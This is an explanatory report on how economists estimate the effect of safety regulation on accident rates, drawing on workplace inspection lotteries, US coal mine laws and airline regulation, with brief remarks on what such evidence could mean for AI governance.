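# Statistical estimates of how regulation changes accident rates in dangerous industries, and what they could show for AI

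## What an estimate of a regulation's effect on accidents involves

Governments regulate mines, factories, airlines, nuclear plants, drugs and chemicals largely to make accidents rarer, and banks to make failures rarer. They pass binding rules and set up agencies to enforce them, and sometimes they let an industry write its own code. Economists have tried to estimate how much each of these measures changes the accident rate. They also have to show that the law or code caused the change, and not something else that happened at the same time. They may have done this for some industries and kinds of measure but not for others.

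*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers working on domestic AI safety rules often draw lessons from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. It describes them as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on "proven frameworks". The evidence on whether those frameworks reduce accidents is uneven.

### Terms

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity during which an accident could happen. Exposure can be measured in flights, hours worked, or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Six accidents in 3 million flights is a rate of 2 per million flights. Dividing by exposure matters because the number of accidents can fall just because there is less activity. A mine that lays off half its miners will probably record fewer injuries even if a safety law has no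 effect.

An intervention is the change whose effect a researcher wants to estimate. It may be a binding rule, which has legal force, such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2015 rule on electronic stability control for heavy vehicles. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid or a rollover. An intervention may also be a new agency, which changes who writes and enforces the rules. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration and centralised the oversight of US air safety in it. A third kind is a non-binding standard, a code or guideline that no law compels a firm to follow, though insurers, customers or trade bodies may press it to. AI developers' responsible scaling policies are non-binding standards in which a company commits to protective measures as its systems become more dangerous, and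 to a pause if it cannot put them in place. *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an advocate of such policies, argues that good ones could reduce risk dramatically but are no substitute for regulation. A fourth kind is inspections, which enforce binding rules. Researchers often study inspections in place of the rules because an inspector visits some firms and not others.

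The average effect is the mean difference that an intervention made to the accident rate of those subject to it. Every plant has two possible accident rates in a given year, one with the rule and one without, and nobody ever observes both. Evaluators call the missing one the counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as a statistical description of what would have happened to the same people in an alternative scenario. In the notation of Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, slightly simplified:

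average effect = E[Y(1) | under the rule] − E[Y(0) | under the rule]

Here Y(1) is a plant's accident rate with the rule, Y(0) is its rate without the rule, and E is the average over the plants the rule covers. The first term can be calculated from accident records, but estimating the second requires an assumption. Research designs differ mainly in which assumption they use.

The estimated average effect also depends on what is being averaged, such as plants or workers. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Among the states that expanded it in 2014, California had 5.4% of the counties but 27.7% of the adults aged 20 to 64, so an average over counties can differ considerably from an average over adults. Similarly, a safety law that helps large plants and does nothing for small ones will look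 less effective when the average is taken over plants rather than workers.

Many studies of accidents use panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same firms, plants or countries over time. *Workplace Safety Laws and Injury Rates* (Smitha et al.), for instance, uses annual data on US states from 1992 to 1997. A researcher can use such data to compare each state with its own past as well as with other states.

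### Why a fall in accidents after a law proves little

Suppose a country passes a safety law and its accident rate halves over the next ten years. The law may have caused all of the fall or none of it. Even without a law, equipment improves, operators learn from earlier failures, and a richer country can afford newer machines and more careful work. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, gives a similar example in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017). Accidents in an industrial process decline after a new regulation, but the cause may be a market or technological change that happened around the same time.

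Even a very large fall in accidents doesn't show how much of it regulation caused. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper in favour of regulating AI, states that regulatory developments contributed to an improvement of more than 1,000-fold in aviation safety. That may well be true, but it would be true whether regulation made flying twice as safe or five hundred times as safe. Jet engines, weather radar and better navigation also came in over the same decades.

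Laws also tend to follow disasters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people, and aviation standards rose significantly after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. If a legislature acts after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even without the new law, because the bad year was partly bad luck.

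A simple before-and-after comparison can also wrongly suggest that a regulation made work more dangerous. After Spain passed an occupational safety and health act in 1995, public statistics showed workplace accident rates rising. A rise like that could come from a shift towards riskier jobs, or from fuller reporting, as easily as from the law itself. *Workers' behavior after safety regulations* (Delgado-Cubillo and Martín Román, 2023) instead uses the individual records behind the statistics and a comparison group.

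### Four designs

The simplest way to estimate the effect is a before-and-after time series. The researcher compares the accident rate in the years before and after the law and attributes the change to the law, assuming that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. With a long series, the researcher can make the weaker assumption that the trend before the law would have continued. A rate that falls by 5% a year both before and after the law then gives no sign of an effect, while a sudden drop of 15% in the year of the law gives some. This still assumes that nothing else changed the trend at the same time, which is hard to check with data from one industry in one country. ACUS notes that repealed rules are useful because they add a third period. If accidents fall when a rule is introduced and rise again when it is repealed, any other explanation has to account for the timing of both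 changes.

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. A regulator draws lots to decide which firms come under the rule, then later compares them with the rest. Since only chance separated the two groups, differences in technology or management should average out. This assumes that the lottery actually decided which firms came under the rule, and that the rule did not change the behaviour of the firms outside it.

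Regulators have occasionally applied rules at random. The Regulatory Review's *Learning What Works in Regulation* describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004 picked 1,000 firms at random from a stock index and lifted its "Uptick Rule", a restriction on short selling that dated from the 1930s, for those firms alone. The experiment showed no substantial gain in market efficiency from the rule, and the commission rescinded it. Safety rules are harder to randomise, because giving members of the public different levels of protection by lot is ethically awkward, treating similar firms differently invites a legal challenge, and firms that know they are in an experiment may behave strategically. ACUS concludes that because of legal, policy and ethical difficulties like these, agencies may be able to randomise only in limited circumstances.

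Without a lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment: an event outside their control that exposes some units to an intervention and spares similar ones. Difference-in-differences is the usual way to analyse one. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. An invented example shows the arithmetic. A new rule covers some chemical plants and not others. Plants under the rule go from 10 accidents per 100 plants to 7, and plants outside it go from 10 to 8. The estimated effect is

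(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −3 + 2 = −1 accident per 100 plants.

Someone who compared only the regulated plants before and after the rule would have attributed the whole fall of 3 to it. The unregulated plants suggest that the rate would have fallen by 2 without the rule. A gap of 1 per 100 could also be luck, and working out how many accidents a study needs to rule that out is a separate calculation. The two groups don't need to start at the same rate. If the unregulated plants had gone from 6 to 4, the estimate would still be −1.

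The estimate relies on the assumption of parallel trends. This means that the average accident rate of the regulated plants would have changed by the same amount as that of the unregulated plants if there had been no rule.

| Accidents per 100 plants | Earlier period | Just before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated plants | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Unregulated plants | 12 | 10 | 8 |

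Accident rates were already falling by 3 per period at the regulated plants and by 2 at the others. If those trends had continued, the regulated plants would have reached 7 without the rule. The true effect would then be zero, and the estimate of −1 would reflect only the old difference in trends. The same subtraction on the two earlier columns also gives −1, even though the rule did not yet exist. Different trends can also hide an effect. If the rate at the regulated plants had been falling by only 1 per period, the expected rate would have been 9, and the rule would have prevented 2 accidents per 100 rather than the 1 that the simple estimate gives.

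Researchers therefore compare trends in earlier periods before they trust a comparison group. Matching past trends are reassuring but cannot prove the assumption, which concerns what would have happened after the starting date without the rule, and nobody can observe that. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) treats possible violations of parallel trends as one of the main areas of recent work on the method. The estimate also requires that the plants did not react before the starting date. If they fitted new valves when the government announced the rule, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. Finally, the rule must not change accidents at the plants outside it, as it would if dangerous work moved there.

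In most real cases, states or countries adopt a law at different dates. For many years, researchers commonly put them all into a single regression that allowed for fixed differences between places and between years. Baker and colleagues warn that when the law's effect varies, such a regression can give an estimate of the wrong size or even the wrong sign. This is partly because the regression uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, so if the law's benefit is still growing among the early adopters, that growth lowers the estimated benefit. They recommend breaking the data into two-group, two-period comparisons like the one above and then averaging those. Accident studies published before about 2020 generally predate that advice.

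Comparing firms that an intervention reaches with firms it doesn't is misleading when the two groups already differ in safety, a problem called selection. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* explains that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deliberately inspects high-risk workplaces, so inspections and injuries are positively correlated in the data even if every inspection prevents injuries. Voluntary codes have a similar problem because the firms that sign up may already have been more careful, or more worried, than others.

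One solution is to use an instrumental variable, a factor that makes firms more likely to receive an intervention but affects accidents in no other way. Suppose an inspectorate opens a new office, giving nearby plants a 30% chance of inspection each year, while similar plants further away have a 10% chance. The nearby plants then have 1 fewer accident per 100 plants than the distant ones. If the office affected accidents only through inspections, the 20 extra inspections per 100 plants prevented 1 accident, or 5 accidents per 100 inspections.

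This estimate assumes that the office affected accidents only through inspections. If the office also ran free training courses, or if the government put it in a district where owners were already replacing old machinery, the estimate is wrong, and dividing by 0.2 has made the error five times larger. Data cannot fully confirm the assumption, so a reader has to judge it from knowledge of the case. Seat belt laws are a fairly persuasive example. US states adopted them at different dates from the end of 1984 onwards, and a researcher can use them as an instrument for belt-wearing, provided that the laws changed road deaths only by getting people to buckle up. Even a good instrument gives the effect only for the firms that were inspected, or the people who wore belts, because of it, so a plant so dangerous that inspectors would have come anyway contributes nothing to the estimate.

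The benefit figures that US agencies publish with a new safety rule usually come from a different procedure. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, describe it for vehicle standards such as the one on stability control. Analysts count the deaths and injuries in the relevant kind of crash, multiply by the share that the technology is expected to prevent, and multiply again by a money value for each. The expected share may come from computer simulations, crash tests or a panel of experts. For the 27 major rules that the Department of Transportation issued on its own in the fiscal years 2007 to 2016, the estimated benefits came to between $22.3 billion and $40.8 billion. These figures are forecasts, possibly good ones, and not measurements of how accidents changed after the rules took effect. The method is also hard to apply to a hazard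 that is too new to have a record of deaths.

### An added measure and a whole regime

Each of these designs estimates an effect relative to some alternative, which is rarely an absence of regulation. An estimate can measure the effect of adding one more rule or inspection to existing regulation, or the effect of a whole regime compared with having almost no safety regulation. The states that Smitha et al. compared all had federal workplace regulation throughout, so differences between them can show only what a state's own laws added. The creation of the Federal Aviation Administration also added to existing regulation, since some aircraft certification had been compulsory since 1926. Whole regimes are much harder to study because they tend to cover an entire country at once, leaving no unregulated firms for comparison. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute, has tried to estimate the total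 effect by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the federal regulations that apply to railroads and relating the count to accident rates from 1975 to 2013, but so much else changed on the railroads in those years that the result is only an association. The boldest claims are nevertheless about whole regimes. For example, commenters on *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* disagreed over whether very good AI safety policies could cut risk tenfold or by a factor nearer 1.25. Adding up the effects of a regime's parts does not give the effect of the whole, because a tenth inspection, for instance, may achieve almost nothing in a plant already made safe by the first nine and the threat of prosecution behind them.

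## Workplace and mine inspections

Economists have measured inspections better than any other part of safety regulation, because inspectorates that can visit only a few workplaces sometimes choose them at random. California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) did so in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%.

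### The California lottery

Cal/OSHA avoided the selection problem by drawing firms for inspection at random, regardless of their own safety records, so the firms it picked should have been no more dangerous, on average, than others in the same industries.

In a textbook trial, the control group would be the firms that entered the same draw and lost. The researchers could not identify those firms, according to a review of the study by CLEAR, a US Department of Labor project that grades research. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region of California. The matched firm also had a single site and at least 10 employees, and inspectors had not visited it in the previous two years. Where several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees. They then applied difference-in-differences to 5,593 yearly records from the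 818 firms.

CLEAR grades the study's evidence as only "moderate". That seems fairer than Levine's (2012) description of the study to a congressional subcommittee as a randomized controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The inspected firms were chosen at random, but the controls were not. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm that the lottery had chosen, so a few skipped firms could have ended up among the controls. Any bias is probably small, though, because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

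Most earlier studies had counted injuries from the logs that the federal regulator, OSHA, makes employers keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to keep fuller ones, and recorded injuries then rise even if the work is no more dangerous. This is a reporting effect, a change in recorded accidents caused by better recording. Levine reports that in the late 1980s, injury rates recorded at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The California study instead used workers' compensation claims, which employees file with an insurer for medical costs and lost wages. An inspection doesn't give anyone a new reason to record these claims differently.

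The 95% confidence interval for the 9.4% fall is wide. The paper gives it as −0.177 to −0.021, which appear to be logarithms because their midpoint converts to a 9.4% fall. In percentages, the range would then be about 2% to 16%. For injury costs, it is about 8% to 40%. The study is good evidence that inspections prevented some injuries, but much weaker evidence of how many. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

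They also found no evidence of job losses. Employment at inspected firms grew by 2.7% relative to the controls (interval −0.5% to 5.8%), payroll by 0.5% (−2% to 3%) and sales by 0.2% (−8.4% to 8.8%). By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the controls had closed. None of these differences is statistically significant. A loss of more than about half a percent of jobs looks unlikely, but the interval for sales includes a fall of 8%.

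An average effect near zero can also combine gains at some plants with losses at others. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that OSHA inspected and fined with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Where fines were below $100 per worker, employment rose by around 5% and closures became rarer. Where fines were higher, employment fell by roughly 1% and the probability of closure rose by 70%. Watson matched plants on their characteristics and checked their earlier trends, but OSHA does not fine plants at random, and those that received large fines may already have been in trouble. The paper covers jobs, pay and closures, but not injuries.

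### The federal lottery

The same three researchers then studied a much larger lottery at OSHA itself. Each year the agency surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, listed the ones with the highest injury rates, and sent each of its 81 area offices the names in its region. If an office could not visit them all, it entered the number it could, and software drew that many at random. Unlike the Californian records, OSHA's show which workplaces were not drawn. The study was also cheap, because government agencies and others were already collecting the data. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) put its budget at about $153,000.

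Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, summarises the results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The sample was 13,251 establishments entered in the inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those picked had 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work over the year of the draw and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of them, and for that 80% the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

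*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), the published paper on the same lottery, reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the gap arises because inspectors also visited establishments that lost the lottery. Four years after the draw, they had visited 78% of the establishments assigned to inspection and 28% of the others. Dividing the 3% by this difference of 50 percentage points gives 6%. The longer period and a different statistical model presumably explain the rest of the gap. The 3% figure has the advantage of following a plan that the researchers published in advance.

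Unlike the Californian data, the federal data have the weakness that employers reported the injuries to OSHA themselves. An inspection might push an employer to keep fuller records, or to hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues tried to limit the problem by counting only serious injuries, which are harder to leave out, and by repeating the analysis without employers that OSHA had ever cited for poor records. About 15% of the sample had no injury data after the draw, but whether a workplace was selected in the draw made almost no difference to whether its data were missing.

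Together, the two lotteries suggest that an inspection reduces injuries at a hazardous workplace by between 3% and 10%. Even a 3% reduction may be worth the cost of an inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of one serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of an injury is worth about $43,000. That comparison omits what employers spent to make the workplace safer.

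### OSHA studies without a lottery

According to *Health and Safety Regulation*, Representative William Steiger, a sponsor of the law that created OSHA, had predicted a far larger drop in injuries, of "50 percent or something like that". Levine's testimony lists three early studies that detected no relation between inspections and injuries, by Smith (1979), Viscusi (1979), and Ruser and Smith (1991). Later papers, including Gray and Scholz (1993) and Haviland and colleagues (2010), found that injuries declined after at least some kinds of inspection. Gray and Mendeloff estimated that the effect of inspections declined over time. If so, it had probably not reached zero by 2001 to 2010, the years of the federal lottery.

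Two biases that work in opposite directions could explain why these studies disagree. Inspectors select dangerous workplaces, which makes inspections look ineffective. But injury rates usually drop soon after a bad spell whether or not an inspector comes, so inspections look more effective than they are in a study that follows a workplace from its worst month onwards. Unless inspections are assigned by lottery, it is hard to know which bias is larger in a given dataset.

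The same doubt applies to the most recent synthesis, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), which collected 37 publications from Europe and North America and pooled the suitable ones with older studies. Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than others, with an interval from 3% to 43%. That reduction is several times the lottery estimates, and most of the pooled studies had no random assignment. An earlier review covered in the synthesis, by Dyreborg and others (2022), found that enforcing safety law reduced the odds of an accident by 5% over follow-ups of three years or more, which is much closer to the lottery estimates.

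### Publicity and targeting

The lotteries cannot measure how the threat of inspection affects safety. If every firm in a dangerous industry takes more care because an inspector might come, inspected and uninspected firms both become safer, and comparing the two groups does not show that shared improvement. The threat could have a larger total effect than the visits, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year.

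In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured something similar using OSHA's press releases. From 2009, OSHA issued one whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer with a $41,000 penalty probably differs little from one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first appears in the local newspaper. Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, to study the penalised employer's neighbours rather than the employer itself.

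In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that one press release led to 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres. OSHA also opened fewer inspections there in response to a death or the hospitalization of several workers, which suggests that serious accidents became rarer. Compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong, perhaps because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand changes. The draft equated the effect of one release on compliance with that of at least 40 extra inspections, and the published version equates it with that of 210, so the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. OSHA kept the penalty cutoffs for press releases internal, which stopped employers from aiming below them. If inspectors knew the cutoffs and raised penalties just above them for employers they thought deserved exposure, employers on either side of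 the cutoffs would be less alike than the method requires.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel used the federal lottery to study whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries with the same number of inspections. They trained machine-learning models on half of the sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this over 250 random splits. One model predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how far an inspection would reduce them. Sending inspectors where the predicted reduction was largest could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Sending them where the predicted number of injuries was highest would have done nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion over the decade. These results come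 from simulations, but they show that the average effect of an inspection depends a good deal on which workplaces are inspected.

### A century of coal mine laws

American coal mining has a longer record, but the effect of regulation is harder to isolate there. Congress increased federal power over mines in steps, from advice to inspection to enforcement, and each law applied nationally, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Mining certainly became safer, with annual deaths per 100,000 miners falling from 329 in 1911–15 to 25 in 1996–97, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

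Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after a series of explosions, including one that killed 361 people at Monongah, West Virginia. The Bureau did research and gave advice but had no power to inspect mines, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*. The Bureau nevertheless claimed a large effect. *Progress In Safety In Coal Mining In The United States* starts from the 1906–10 death rate from gas and dust explosions, which was 1.059 per million tons of coal. At that rate, explosions would have killed 13,480 people between the Bureau's founding and the start of 1934. They actually killed 6,373, so about 7,100 lives were apparently saved.

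This assumes that the rate in five exceptionally bad years would have continued for the next 23. Those years included the disasters that led Congress to act, and the rate would probably have fallen anyway. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, credits the Bureau's technology with making explosions rarer, but finds only a modest improvement in underground coal mining accidents generally. He considers the workers' compensation laws that 44 states passed between 1911 and 1921 far more important for industrial safety, because they made accidents expensive for employers. Graebner, in *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period*, judges that the early Bureau had minimal effect. Deaths from explosions fell measurably during the advisory period, with a plausible technical cause, but there was no clear effect on accidents as a whole. None of these works offers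 a causal estimate.

Six coal mine explosions killed 276 men in 1940, and Congress passed an inspection law the next year. The law gave federal inspectors the right to enter a mine but not the power to make owners obey their orders, as the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* pointed out at the time. Congress passed further laws in 1952, 1969 and 1977.

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested the laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 with an interrupted time series. The method fits a trend to the yearly fatality rate and allows it to shift when a law arrives. For a single law, the usual form is

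fatality rate in year t = a + b·t + c·L + d·S + error

Here L is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, and S counts the years since the law. A negative c means an immediate drop in deaths, and a negative d means the rate began to improve faster than the old trend b. With three laws, the equation has a separate c and d for each. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, compared fatality rates among underground miners in the decade before the 1969 law and the decade after it.

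| Law | Federal powers | Finding on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Research and advice | Neither study tests it |
| 1941 | Entry to mines, no power to compel | Significant fall (Lewis-Beck and Alford) |
| 1952 | Wider authority | Lewis-Beck and Alford credit no significant fall to it; no decline from 1950 to 1969 (Weeks and Fox) |
| 1969 | Stronger inspectorate, fines | Significant fall (both studies) |
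| 1977 | New act and new agency | Too late for Lewis-Beck and Alford; few years of data in Weeks and Fox |

The 1941 law, which let inspectors examine mines but not compel changes, appears to have saved lives, while a later law that strengthened their authority does not. One possible reason is publicity. According to EBSCO, the early inspections carried no sanctions, but the published reports gradually influenced public opinion, and miners' unions set up safety committees that ordered men out of dangerous areas. This would fit what Johnson found about press releases. But the 1941 estimate may reflect something other than the law. The law followed a terrible year, so some improvement was likely without it. Aldrich's figures for all coal mining injuries also don't show a faster decline around that time. They fell by about 3% a year between 1931 and 1939 and by a little over 2% a year between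 1939 and 1950.

The case for the 1969 law is stronger because two studies agree and research on individual mines supports them. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections under the law reduced deaths, disabling injuries and minor injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, studied 535 underground mines from 1973 to 1975 and estimated that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. This effect is much larger than the estimate from either lottery, but it comes from a statistical model of mines that inspectors did not choose at random. Weeks and Fox add that deaths rose again in the early 1980s as the number of inspectors fell and the rules loosened, though a few years of correlation cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

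The evidence is weakest for the 1977 act, which created today's Mine Safety and Health Administration. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?*, written by critics of federal safety regulation, argues that no reliable evidence shows the act made mines safer. The studies above cannot settle the question because their data end too early.

Newer work uses accidents themselves as natural experiments. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied underground coal mines after a disaster in the same state and found that the mines became safer but less productive. Frightened managers and miners, rather than inspectors, may have produced much of this change. At published monetary values for lives and injuries, the lost productivity cost 2.51 times what the added safety was worth.

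## Airlines and aviation authorities

Accidents on American airlines are now so rare that it is hard to measure what made the airlines safe. Passengers boarded scheduled US flights more than 8 billion times between 2015 and 2024, and accidents on those flights killed 14 people, according to *Divided by Design* (Woolard 2026). Economists have studied how accidents relate to airlines' profits, fines and lawsuits, and how accidents changed after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. None of this work measures what the country gained from having an aviation safety regulator.

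### The founding of the FAA

The 1958 act gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) powers over air traffic control, safety rules and enforcement that several bodies had previously shared. In an undergraduate history thesis, Woolard argues that this reform and the later creation of an independent accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, were the foundation of the improvement in safety since then. The evidence is mainly that the improvement followed these changes.

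The timing doesn't fit very well. Deaths peaked in the 1960s, the agency's first full decade, when 112 accidents killed 2,075 people. Woolard attributes this to the time a new agency needs to standardise and enforce procedures. That is reasonable, but an argument that allows a delay of any length would fit almost any series in which accidents eventually fell.

Flying was getting safer per passenger even while the number of deaths rose. Woolard's figures give about 3.3 deaths per million passengers in the early 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 0.002 in 2015–24. But airlines began to fly jets at almost the same time as the FAA opened, so these figures can't separate the FAA's effect from that of jets. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found that accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year from 1955 to 1986, and credited this mainly to technology, including radar, jets, autopilots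 and better flight simulators.

Rose's series has only three full years before the 1958 act, too few to establish the earlier trend. The table in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* starts in 1960, after the act. But the government has published airline safety statistics since 1927, according to Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*. A researcher could use the older figures to test for a break in the trend, as Lewis-Beck and Alford did for the coal mine laws. The test would still lack a comparison group, because every American airline came under the agency at once. Foreign airlines are a possible substitute, but they bought jets on their own schedules, and their regulators' rules were also changing.

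### Deregulation in 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares, routes and entry to the industry. Critics feared that price competition would push airlines to skimp on maintenance and training. Rose examined this in three papers. The first, a 1987 draft of an article published in 1989, fits a trend to the whole industry's yearly accident rate from 1955 to 1986 and allows for a shift in the rate at deregulation, like the study of the coal mine laws.

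Rose found no statistically significant shift in accidents per departure. The total number of accidents was about 30% below its trend, which if anything suggests improvement. In the same paper, Rose compared 31 airlines from 1955 to 1983 and found weak evidence that less profitable airlines had more accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link to profits with more data, on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. The paper treats each airline's yearly accident count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with

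expected accidents = departures × exp(b·profit margin in the previous year + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the share that were international, and whether the airline flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. The estimate of b was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, was therefore associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over time, so it probably doesn't arise only because good managers produce both profits and safety. It was clearest among the smaller airlines, with no clear link among the largest.

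Rose (1991), *Fear of Flying?*, the working-paper version of a 1992 article, extended the trend test to 1990 and again found no significant change after deregulation, although accident rates in the last four years were slightly above the trend. The paper also reviews other studies. Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated that a passenger's risk of death on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that already existed in 1978 and 1 in 870,000 on new airlines, but only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and those three had one fatal accident each. Oster and Zorn (1989) found that accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, against 54% for all accidents. If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, the share of accidents that began this way should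 have risen.

These results concern price controls, not safety regulation, which the 1978 act left "very much in place", according to Airlines for America, the airlines' trade body. Because airlines flew under FAA safety rules both before and after the act, the results cannot show whether the rules kept them safe despite the new competition, or whether insurers, passengers and pilots would have given them enough reason to stay safe without the rules. Rose's 1990 model cannot settle this either, because its main version gives each year its own average accident rate to account for anything that affected all airlines at once, such as new technology or stricter regulation. That is sensible in a study of profits, but it means the model cannot separate the effect of a nationwide safety rule from other changes that affected all airlines in the same year.

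In 1978 the FAA tightened safety rules only for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. It raised the requirements for pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time set a minimum list of equipment. Passenger deaths per million passengers on these airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents. Rose writes that the rules appear to have had a dramatic effect.

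Jet airlines, which the new rules did not cover, also became safer. Their accidents per departure fell by 54% over nearly the same period, and the risk of death calculated by Barnett and Higgins fell by about two-thirds. If commuter airlines would have improved as much without the new rules, the rules had little or no effect. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. Deregulation also complicated it by letting jet airlines abandon small towns, where the larger commuter airlines usually replaced them. These larger airlines had about half as many deaths per passenger as commuter airlines in general, so their growth would have lowered the average death rate for commuter airlines even under the old rules.

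### Fines and lawsuits

The FAA has done little to measure the effect of its enforcement. In *Aviation Safety* (1996), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA study how to define aviation safety in measurable terms. The GAO later recorded that the FAA had not developed criteria for doing so. The most direct evidence on the effect of enforcement is in Funari's doctoral dissertation, *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (2011).

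Funari followed 98 airlines quarter by quarter from 1990 to mid-2006. The study related injuries and "events" (accidents plus less serious incidents) to whether the FAA had fined the airline in any of the previous four quarters, and to the number of injury lawsuits filed against it in federal court. The fullest model allows for fixed differences between airlines, a separate trend for each airline, and changes that affected all of them in a given quarter. The table gives this model's estimates for the quarter immediately after the enforcement, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

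| | Events per airline | Injuries per airline |
|---|---|---|
| Average in a quarter | 0.35 | 1.44 |
| Change after at least one FAA fine | +0.04 (−0.04 to +0.12) | +0.8 (−0.9 to +2.4) |
| Change after 10 more lawsuits | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) | −1.2 (−1.9 to −0.5) |

Funari concludes that public enforcement has a negligible effect on safety at major airlines, whereas 10 more lawsuits in a quarter are associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries. The injury data are too imprecise to show that the effect of enforcement is negligible, because the interval runs from a large increase to a reduction of 0.9 injuries, about 60% of the average. The estimate for events is more informative, because its interval excludes a reduction of more than about 11%.

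Even that holds only if the FAA did not aim its fines at airlines that were becoming more dangerous. It probably did, at least in part. From late 1998 it targeted inspections according to each airline's risk, and Funari accepts that such targeting would make fines look less useful than they are. The positive association between fines and events also appears in the years before 1998, which suggests this policy didn't create it. But inspectors could have singled out troubled airlines under the older system too, and including four quarters of past fines does not remove the problem if an airline's decline lasts longer than a year.

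Only 18 of the 98 airlines were in the sample from start to finish, and 49 left before the end, most of them through bankruptcy. The FAA put six out of business by revoking their operating certificates, the most severe action it can take. The estimates don't count any accidents the revocations prevented, because a grounded airline drops out of the data.

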